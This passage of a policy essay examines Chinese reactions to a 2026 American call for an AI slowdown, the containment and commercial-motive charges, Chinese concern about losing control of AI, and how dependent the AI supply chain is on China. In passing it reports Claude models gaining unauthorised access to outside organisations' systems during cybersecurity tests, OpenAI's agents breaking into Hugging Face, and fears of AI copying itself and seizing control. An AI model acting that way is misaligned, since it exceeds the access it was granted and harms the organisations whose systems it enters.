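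Academics criticised the idea of an AI cold war well before this dispute. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do damage even if no race was under way, because it discourages caution and makes the other country look like an enemy. In 2021, Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova used patents and the market value of the companies holding them to test the claim that only the United States and China count in AI. They found little support for it and worried that people would use it to fend off regulation. Their finding is dated, since their data predate today's large language models and the companies now building frontier models are overwhelmingly American and Chinese. Their worry about regulation is still relevant, because American officials answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by pointing to China.

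### Is "no moratorium" containment too?

Those officials objected quickly, and Trump did so within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

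The Global Times responded the next day by treating the two American camps as one. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think both positions come from the same wish to contain China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says officials want to keep American dominance and companies talk of slowing down to put pressure on China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the companies' warnings a "packaged narrative" that protects capital. Qi cites a Stanford report as evidence of American anxiety. The report puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

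This is partly correct. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, and both camps want the United States to stay ahead. But refusing to stop one's own work doesn't hold anyone else back. According to Hsiao, European governments also said that halting AI was not an option, and few people would accuse them of defending American hegemony. China hasn't stopped either. Johnson's later support for tighter hardware controls is much better evidence of containment than anything he said about a moratorium. Trump's record is mixed, since he loosened the chip controls in December 2025.

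It is hard to say what would refute the experts' theory. If slowing down and carrying on are both containment, then American behaviour on that question can't be evidence for or against the theory. The same could happen with chips. A ban is containment, but some American supporters of chip sales say that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and a determined critic could call that containment too.

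Some American positions ought to count against the charge of containment. For example, an official might offer to lift the chip controls in return for verified limits on both countries, or accept a treaty that let China catch up. Lifland's proposal is a real example, because the United States would stop first and would restrict China only if talks failed. It comes from a small research group rather than anyone in power, so it isn't evidence of what the US government wants, but it shows that not all Americans who ask for a slowdown are asking China to go first.

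Ma also predicted that "No company will actually slow down." By the end of November, Anthropic had committed to two small experiments. One is a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly stronger model to help build the next one, and the other is a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training. Lifland estimates that the wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this figure is a little low. Ma was wrong if he meant that no company would do anything, but he has been right so far if he meant that no company would give up much.

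### The commercial explanation

Many Americans who distrust Amodei think he is protecting Anthropic rather than the United States. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a rush of state AI laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. After the September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to end open-source AI and put enormous power in Anthropic's hands. The BBC reported his comment, and the Global Times repeated it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have also dismissed the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving.

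Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that fear of a technology could benefit the company that makes it. Once people believe that the technology will decide national security, he said, they treat the company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises barriers for newcomers and lifts the company's valuation. Chip controls would help Anthropic more directly, by holding back its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic.

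The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also thinks the comparison with bank supervisors fails, because banks listen to supervisors who can punish them, and outside evaluators such as METR have no such power. Even if Amodei is sincere, his large financial stake may lead him to prefer the safety measures that cost his company least.

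Anthropic has answered the charge several times. Replying to Sacks in 2025, Amodei said that start-ups were among its most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies. In the September essay, he wrote that favouring regulation had exposed the company to accusations of "regulatory capture", and in November he wrote that it had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Palihapitiya's version of the charge also conflicts with Amodei's statement that he doesn't oppose open models.

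The clearest example of lost revenue is Anthropic's decision in 2025 to stop serving companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to do that, unless it feared that the customers were copying its models. The decision therefore weakens the purely commercial explanation but strengthens the charge of containment, because Anthropic gave up revenue to keep its technology away from China.

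The choice of target is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A company that wanted only to weaken its rivals would also want to keep chips from a strong French competitor, and Amodei has no objection to selling chips to democracies. But no French company currently threatens Anthropic as much as the Chinese ones do, so he has given up very little by favoring democracies.

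## What other Chinese official and expert voices say

Chinese state newspapers were calling American AI policy containment eighteen months before Amodei's essay. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) came out on 27 March, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American competitors with a cheap and capable open-weight model. The unnamed writer was responding to several American actions. The Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Washington had just added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to its export control list. American intelligence agencies had also reported that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030.

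The writer argues that Americans treat every Chinese breakthrough as a threat and then try to suppress it, so the "China AI threat" is an old accusation now applied to AI. The piece already contains two parts of the September argument, that the United States wants "to exclude China from the global technology system" and that its blockades disrupt global supply chains. It does not mention the danger of AI escaping human control, and it uses the phrase "loss of control" to mean America's loss of control over the AI field.

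The writer's main precedent, the US exclusion of Chinese electric cars and batteries, is weak. The American industry developed slowly afterward, but the writer attributes this to the "technological and supply chain shortcomings" of American companies, which might have existed even without the restrictions.

Anthropic itself became a target after it published its *2028* paper on 14 May 2026. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, replied in June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. Its reporters called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed", since Trump and Xi had agreed in May to open talks on AI between their governments. They also argued that Anthropic had a commercial motive, citing its advertisements for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year and a price comparison in which its models cost two to three times as much as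 OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. The prices give Anthropic a reason to fear Chinese competitors, but they don't show that this fear produced the paper. The reporters did not discuss AI safety or the merits of Anthropic's proposals.

### How safety entered the argument

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Global Times published a formal editorial on AI safety, *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026). It responds to a *New York Times* commentary that said Americans view frontier AI as something like nuclear weapons, while the Chinese treat it more like nuclear energy. The Global Times liked the comparison and wrote that "China does not deny that AI poses risks" and that the best way to manage them is to let more people take part in governance and to open the technology to scrutiny.

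This supplies a reason that the 13 September commentary left out. If openness makes AI safer, cutting China off could make it more dangerous. But nuclear energy is an awkward model for openness, because international inspectors check civilian reactors and the main supplier countries, including China since 2004, restrict exports of the most sensitive equipment. Those restrictions are export controls too, though they depend largely on whether a buyer accepts inspection, whereas Amodei's depend on the buyer's political system. The editorial writers also note that AI models are cheap to copy and retrain. That makes models hard to monopolise, but also makes it hard to recall a dangerous one.

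China Daily, another English-language state newspaper, came closer to claiming that nobody can exclude China. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), its editorial of 6 August, responded to two events. The investor Kevin O'Leary had said that Chinese money was funding opposition to data centres in Utah, and later admitted that he had no evidence. American officials had also just met AI companies to finalise a voluntary governance framework that exempts Chinese open-weight models from government safety testing. In practice, the editors wrote, American companies could go on using and distilling those models. They took the exemption as an admission that Chinese open-weight AI is "too important to ignore".

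The exemption is weak evidence for that. A government that wants to test models before release can do little about one people have already downloaded, and exempting a model from testing doesn't mean endorsing it. The editors treat the exemption as a compliment and never ask whether the models should be tested.

By September the Global Times already had most of its argument, and its news reports after Amodei's essay mainly applied it to him. In the first report, early on 14 September, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing will need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar difficulty in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. If Washington restricts China's access to compute, she asked,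 "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The Cold War arms control treaties suggest that the US could both restrict China and cooperate with it, but Lee is right that Amodei's plan gives China little reason to agree.

Chen's report, published just before midnight the same day, responds to Trump and House Speaker Johnson instead. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". Two days later the paper portrayed Amodei and the opponents of a slowdown as partners in containment, and on 18 September it returned to the commercial motive.

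### What the ministries said

The Foreign Ministry was much more restrained. On 14 September a reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Musk, and about Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. According to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. In Xinhua's account, Guo named nobody and did not mention containment, chips or supply chains.

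The English wording is also harsher than the Chinese. "Fear-mongering" implies exaggerating a danger, most naturally the danger from AI. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo speaks of spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), which could equally mean claims that China is a threat. The reporter had asked about both. The Chinese headline has "AI threat narratives", but Guo's quoted words don't include "AI" at that point, so his answer doesn't show that he denies AI is dangerous.

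The Commerce Ministry used stronger language about an advisory of 8 September, in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Answering a question about the advisory, the ministry's spokesperson called it "further proof" (又一明证) of American technological hegemony in AI. Stan, writing in The Next Web, applied that phrase to Amodei's essay, but Xinhua posted the Chinese text of the ministry's statement late on 9 September, three days before the essay was published.

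Stan probably made the mistake because the Global Times put the ministry's older remarks in its report on Amodei. The Associated Press reporters kept the two apart. The error matters because Stan goes on to say that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post like White House policy, when it was answering three US government agencies.

The ministry did have companies like Anthropic in mind. Its spokesperson said that certain American AI companies were abusing their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements, and that the distillation charges seemed intended to justify those terms. Xinhua's English report, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), omits this passage. Both versions end with an offer of constructive talks on AI and a threat of countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext for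 suppressing Chinese companies.

Other official statements from 2026 follow the same pattern:

- On 24 April, in Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), Guo called American claims about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless".
- On 5 June another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers, as reported by Zhao (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*.
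- In July the Commerce Ministry gave the government's first direct reply to the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models to build K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The government therefore shares the newspapers' complaint that Washington is suppressing Chinese technology. Neither Guo's reply nor the Commerce Ministry's September statement includes the further claim that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so Beijing is better described as tolerating that claim than as having adopted it. Guo may also have been avoiding a quarrel ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet.

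### Chinese concern about losing control of AI

Chinese policy documents treated loss of control over AI as a real danger well before the dispute. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide for developers and regulators. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework isn't law, and companies can ignore it without penalty, but the danger it describes is close to the one that worries Amodei.

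Statements from senior leaders are harder to interpret, because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and in Chinese technology policy "secure and controllable" has often meant equipment that foreigners can't cut off or use for spying. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China was improving its laws and ethical principles to make AI "safe, secure and controllable". ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, but an intelligence chief may be thinking of foreign hackers or political unrest. The framework is better evidence because it describes machines that act for themselves.

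Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the Global Times in September that Amodei was protecting his company's competitive advantage. Four months earlier, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) had written that Chinese and American experts were still seriously discussing the loss of control over AI in unofficial meetings. Xiao also warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack and may retaliate for an accident, a danger that gets less attention in Amodei's essay. Xiao therefore wants the two countries to tell each other about major AI incidents and discuss how they test models.

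*Beyond the AI race* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), puts loss of control first among the frontier risks. Xiao wrote the article in August for a think tank run by China Daily. Xiao adds that while much of the international debate has concentrated on such risks, China has consistently emphasised unequal access to AI. A Chinese official can therefore believe that AI might escape control and still consider that risk less urgent than poorer countries' lack of computing power.

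Tsinghua CISS's June report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), draws on unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. There have been 14 rounds since October 2019, according to the Chinese edition. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology, which is useful preparation because two governments can't agree to report "loss of control" incidents until they agree on what counts as one. The talks are less useful as a guide to Chinese opinion, since people who attend talks on AI safety probably care about it already. Xiao's impression that many experts on both sides share the same concerns may not hold among people who don't attend.

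Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further than the officials. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an international statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met Western colleagues in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI with them. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. None of these scientists had an American lead to protect or a stake in Anthropic's sales, so the motives that critics attribute to Amodei don't explain their warnings.

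### Do state media accept the risk and reject the messenger?

Other Chinese official and expert voices mostly treat the risks of advanced AI as real. Chen uses American companies' disclosures as evidence that advanced AI can go beyond its developers' intended limits. On 9 September Anthropic said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had said on 1 September that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. Even a Global Times press release from August, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), opens with the question of how humans should coexist with machines that begin to think.

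Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, told the Global Times that AI companies can gain from exaggerating the dangers of their own products. If so, readers should also be wary of the disclosures that Chen relies on. The two reports are compatible if companies exaggerate distant catastrophes more than recent accidents. That is plausible, because the organisation whose system Claude entered can check what happened. Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

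However, state media accept the risk only in general terms. The dangerous incidents they describe happened at American companies, while they present China as a source of rules, open models and training for poorer countries. Accepting that AI could escape control commits them to little if all their examples are foreign.

Official attention to the risk may not be stable either. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how the country views its own technological and economic position. A government that thinks it is falling behind has more reason to choose growth. If this account is right, a framework written when Beijing was confident is a poor guide to what it would do if it became worried about its position.

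### Opinion inside Chinese AI companies

On 13 September, the day of the Global Times commentary, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that went viral in China. Zhang translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make AI calculations run quickly on a chip, and expects AI to match him at this within six months to a year. He imagines that the future could be either communism, with far higher living standards for everyone, or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI.

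Liu thinks permanent control by Anthropic would lead to the second future. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. His complaint differs from the one in the Global Times, since a Chinese company that kept the best AI to itself would produce the same future.

Liu says he keeps working because other companies' models would end his career even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei makes a similar argument about American companies, saying they can't slow down by more than their lead. On Liu's reasoning, a slowdown would help only if it covered everyone.

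One popular post can't show what most Chinese developers think, but Liu isn't the only person at DeepSeek to worry publicly about AI. In November 2025 his colleague Chen Deli told a conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most human work within twenty years and that technology companies would need to act as "defenders" of society. Both men spoke more about jobs and power than about AI escaping control.

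Anthropic has given Chinese users specific reasons to distrust it. ChinAI's *Around the Horn*, a digest of Chinese writing on AI, includes an article about code that the company quietly added to its programming tool, Claude Code, in April 2026 to identify Chinese users. Anthropic removed the code about three months later. The digest also summarises an essay by Ruixiang Li of Xiamen University, who argues that American AI giants have become almost sovereign powers with influence over all kinds of public policy. Li shares Liu's fear of private power, but rather than putting the models in everybody's hands, as Liu proposes, Li wants China to uphold national sovereignty and stop private AI companies from overriding the public interest.

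Executives have their own reasons to support openness, because free models win users abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the newsletter and podcast that published Zhang's article, the founders of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu have publicly recommitted to open source. Around the same time, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry and China's economic planning agency were considering export controls on model weights. Such controls would undercut the Global Times' description of China as an open supplier, and Liu's hope of open frontier AI would then depend on Beijing as well as on Anthropic.

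Chinese companies have accepted some restraint in principle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below limits they had set. But Zhipu isn't slowing down. One of its co-founders has said that before the end of 2026 China will have a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for finding security flaws in software.

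### What a sample of English-language articles cannot show

A handful of articles can show when each part of the containment argument appeared, but not how common the argument is in Chinese media. If a newspaper published two hundred articles about AI in a month and five of them accused the United States of containment, someone who collected only those five would overestimate how often the paper made that accusation.

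People's Daily Online had republished the first Global Times report by early afternoon on 14 September, and Sputnik also relayed it. This shows that editors at other state outlets approved of the report, but not that anyone else had independently reached the same conclusion.

Content analysis, in which researchers classify a large sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results, would help answer the question of frequency. In research published in 2020, Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer used such methods to compare AI coverage on WeChat and People's Daily Online, and found it mostly favourable to the technology. The articles they studied predate ChatGPT and the 2022 chip controls. A study of the present dispute would need Chinese-language articles from before and after 12 September, including ones that never mention the United States. It would also have to count accusations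 of containment separately from warnings about loss of control, because the same article can contain both.

Even a perfect count would measure only what people publish. Liu Shengyu stops partway through describing communism, saying he worries that the censors would otherwise block the post. Chinese writers who agree with Amodei about export controls would have far more reason to keep quiet.

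## Whether China can be left out of the AI supply chain

China is very hard to replace in some parts of the AI supply chain and barely present in others, a distinction the Global Times commentary does not make. In August 2026 Rhodium Group divided the chain into eight layers and compared China's market share in each with that of a "G7+" bloc (the G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel). China dominates raw materials and device manufacturing, and it leads in energy. The bloc dominates chips, cloud computing and applications, and it leads slightly in networks. The two are level in AI models.

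These scores are only a rough guide to who can exclude whom. Many of the bloc's strengths belong to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, which may not always follow Washington. Market share also doesn't show how hard a supplier is to replace. That depends on whether other factories can make the same part and have spare capacity, so a supplier with 5% of a market can be harder to drop than one with 40%.

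Whether other countries can refuse Chinese inputs is also a separate question from whether they can deny inputs to China. China could be irreplaceable as a seller of magnets and still have no alternative to foreign suppliers for the best chipmaking machines.

### Minerals and magnets

China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, according to Rhodium Group. Refining separates a usable metal from its ore, so a country with plenty of ore still depends on China if it has nowhere else to refine it. Western governments have talked for years about finding other suppliers, but since 2020 China has accounted for about 90% of the growth in global supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths.

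Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong permanent magnets that electric motors, robots and some chipmaking machines need. Nearly all of these magnets contain a little dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of both. The AI industry also needs gallium and germanium. Gallium goes into chips for radio signals and power supplies, and almost all of it comes from China. Germanium is an ingredient of optical fibre, and China produces about 79% of the world's supply.

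Other countries have ore, so they could eventually do without Chinese minerals. The International Energy Agency estimates that a rare earth mine outside China takes an average of about eight years to develop. A mine started today would begin producing around 2034, well after the three to five years that Amodei thinks will matter most. More germanium could come sooner, because it is a by-product of zinc production and small producers already operate in the United States, Canada and Belgium. Rhodium Group thinks they could expand if data-centre companies committed to buying their output and governments guaranteed a minimum price. Without that guarantee, Chinese producers could undercut them and put them out of business.

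Denying minerals to China would be difficult too. Chinese factories account for over half of the world's demand for copper, lithium, nickel and cobalt, so the countries that mine these metals would have to give up their largest customer.

### What China's export restrictions did to foreign buyers

In minerals, China has done most of the excluding so far. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in response to American chip controls, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced much broader controls, which would have covered magnets and other goods made abroad if they contained as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium.

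After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing paused the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also paused the gallium and germanium ban until 27 January, except for American military users. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) calls this goodwill. Such short extensions also preserve the threat of controls while the two governments negotiate over trade.

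Beijing never paused the April 2025 licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and they cover the metals behind the worst reported shortages. One is yttrium, which manufacturers use in coatings for jet engines and chipmaking machines. Direct shipments to the United States practically stopped, and exports to the rest of the world fell by about 30%, according to Chinese customs data in TechSpot's *The world is running out of yttrium*. By February 2026 the price had risen 69-fold and two suppliers were turning some customers away (Reuters, *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage*, 2026). American chipmakers were also running low on scandium, of which the world produces only several tens of tonnes a year. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said this put production of new 5G chips at risk (Taipei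 Times, 2026).

In the first half of 2026, Japan imported 13 tonnes of the metal dysprosium, 82% less than in the same months of 2024, and in four of the six months it imported none. Its imports of yttrium, another metal, fell by 74%. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) takes these figures from the newspaper Nikkei. Beijing was also restricting trade with Japan over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, so the technology dispute may explain only part of the drop.

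Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, found that the April controls did little to reduce China's exports of finished magnets for 2025 as a whole, while exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. British companies mostly suffered delays rather than a complete cut-off. China encourages exports of magnets rather than oxides because this keeps the more valuable manufacturing at home. It also makes Chinese magnets harder to refuse, since a foreign company that wants to make its own may be unable to get the metal.

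The restrictions caused shortages, but American companies kept building AI data centres throughout. One chip executive rated the yttrium shortage "a nine out of ten", and another expected longer waits and higher costs even if no factory shut down immediately. A complete ban lasting several years would be much more serious, and no foreign industry has yet faced one.

### Energy equipment

Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the projected American figure. Huawei's main AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing, so 280 gigawatts of data centres using Huawei's system would do about as much computing as 110 gigawatts using Nvidia's.

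Cheap electricity helps China withstand exclusion, but it doesn't make other countries dependent on China, because their data centres don't run on Chinese power. Those countries do need equipment to generate, carry and store electricity. The United States doesn't make enough of this equipment, and Japan and South Korea are preparing to expand production. American, German and Japanese companies dominate the market for large gas turbines. Chinese batteries are the hardest equipment to replace, because China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells, and even South Korean battery makers depend on Chinese materials such as graphite.

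### Chips and the machines that make them

In chips, however, China depends on the bloc. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Companies in the bloc also control the software used to design chips, and materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron has the rest. The Chinese company CXMT planned to start mass production of one version in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its plans unproven.

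Governments can therefore deny these inputs to China, and since 2022 they have denied many of them. They could go further, because Chinese chip factories still run largely on foreign machines, which would gradually wear out without servicing and spare parts. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was considering for its year-end defence budget, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines and supplying parts for them.

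Beijing could respond by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which the makers of those machines need. The threat of retaliation therefore limits how freely each side can use its choke point. The American choke point may weaken first. Foreign companies still sell about three-quarters of the chipmaking equipment that China buys, but in the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five leading foreign companies' sales in China fell by about 3% a year, while the top five Chinese companies grew by 36% a year.

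Advanced Chinese chips are easy to refuse because hardly anyone outside China relies on them. Older "legacy" chips, which manage power, read sensors and control motors, are a bigger problem. They make up nearly 90% of chip units sold, and a single humanoid robot might contain about 1,000 of them. China's share of world production rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025 and could reach half by 2030. American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese companies also make legacy chips, so buyers could avoid Chinese ones by paying more, but the extra cost will rise if Chinese competition drives the other producers out.

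### Cloud computing

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15%, according to an estimate by the American research group Epoch AI, cited by Rhodium Group. Most customers outside China don't need a Chinese cloud provider and would lose almost nothing by refusing one. China's data centres can't yet meet demand at home, which leaves little capacity to sell abroad.

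Washington would find it harder to keep Chinese developers from using cloud computing than to refuse cloud services from China. Chinese developers can rent American chips abroad, and Washington can stop them only if the companies that own the chips check who is using them.

### A data centre without Chinese parts

Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Texas using nothing from China. The most expensive parts already come from outside China. Nvidia designs the processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said a data centre of this size would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia.

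The Chinese parts are cheaper and easier to overlook. They probably include magnets in the cooling fans and pumps, batteries for backup power, legacy chips in the power supplies, and optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the largest suppliers of transceivers. The core of the optical fibre contains germanium, and one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary rack of servers.

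The danger is that there might be no germanium to buy; a higher price would hardly matter. If the fibre contained two tonnes of it at $5,000 a kilogram, to use invented figures, the germanium would cost $10 million, or 0.02% of a $50 billion project. At ten times the price, it would still be only 0.2%.

Replacing finished parts would cost more. Morgan Stanley estimated that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $131,000 without Chinese components, compared with $46,000 with them. The price of a data centre would rise by a smaller proportion, because so much of the money goes on chips that China doesn't make. If Chinese parts made up 5% of a $50 billion project and the substitutes cost three times as much, the project would cost 10% more, or an extra $5 billion. That is a large increase, but a company already spending $50 billion could probably afford it.

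Time is the bigger obstacle. The company could buy legacy chips and transceivers from other countries once factories there had spare capacity, perhaps within a year or two. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive, whichever country makes them, and new rare earth mines take about eight years to develop. The company could avoid most Chinese parts fairly soon, but if it also required the rare earths in every magnet to be mined outside China, it might have to wait until the mid-2030s.

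One company could also do this much more easily than a whole industry. It could outbid everyone else for the germanium that Canada and Belgium produce, but there wouldn't be enough for every American data centre.

### What the download figures for Chinese models measure

The Global Times' best numbers are for open-weight models. Its 18 September investigation, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face report for the figure that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads. The next sentence in the investigation mentions the 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but doesn't specify whether that number comes from the same report. Rhodium Group gives the same 41% share from Hugging Face data for 2025, with more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models against about 1.6 billion, or 31%, for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models had over 1.4 billion downloads and DeepSeek's had 484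 million, so the two companies accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the Chinese total.

The 41% is a share of downloads from Hugging Face, not of the AI that people use. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, so a program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers adds one. Closed models such as Claude don't appear in the count because nobody can download them. The 41% may understate use inside China, where Hugging Face is blocked and developers often get their models from other sites.

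Derivatives need similar caution because the term covers any model whose uploader lists it as based on another. Many are copies compressed to fit on smaller computers, and many have hardly any users.

Companies' decisions are better evidence of how much they rely on Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by sending its engineers' routine requests to models from Zhipu and Moonshot. The coding tool Cursor adopted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to the China Daily editorial *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026), which argues that the two countries' AI industries cannot be separated. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident that alarmed Amodei, the company first tried closed commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with Zhipu's GLM 5.2, running on its own computers.

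However, most of these companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap or convenient, and could switch to others. Rhodium Group notes that switching models is much easier than switching hardware, and many companies already use several models at once. Some have cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90% by sending routine work to cheaper models. Going back could raise their costs as much as tenfold, unless they found cheap American alternatives. Refusing Chinese models would therefore be expensive for heavy users, but few would have to stop working.

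### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model, and what a ban could still do

Once people have copied an open-weight model's files, they can run it without an internet connection or any contact with the company that made it, so neither the developer nor a government can switch it off. To withdraw it, officials would have to find and delete every copy, including copies in other countries and models that somebody has renamed or retrained. A closed model is easier to withdraw because it runs on its owner's computers, and the owner can stop answering requests.

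A ban could still reach a good deal:

- **Hosting.** Hugging Face and GitHub are American companies, so Washington could order them to remove Chinese models. People could still find them on foreign sites, but with more effort and a greater risk of downloading a copy that somebody had tampered with.
- **Public procurement.** Governments can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, proposed to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. The China Daily editorial objects to a later bill that would ban government use of Chinese robots.
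- **Updates.** A downloaded model stays as it was on the day of the download. If a ban kept new Chinese releases out, the old copies would still work, but within a year or two they would be far behind.
- **Liability.** Washington could put Chinese developers on a sanctions list or make their American customers legally responsible for security failures. Many companies would give the models up on their lawyers' advice, even if using them at home remained legal.

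Rhodium Group discusses sanctions and other measures that stop short of a blanket ban. Senator Josh Hawley went further in January 2025 with a bill to ban imports of any AI technology from China, whose wording could cover downloads. Police could enforce such a law against a large company, but hardly against a student with a downloaded copy on a laptop.

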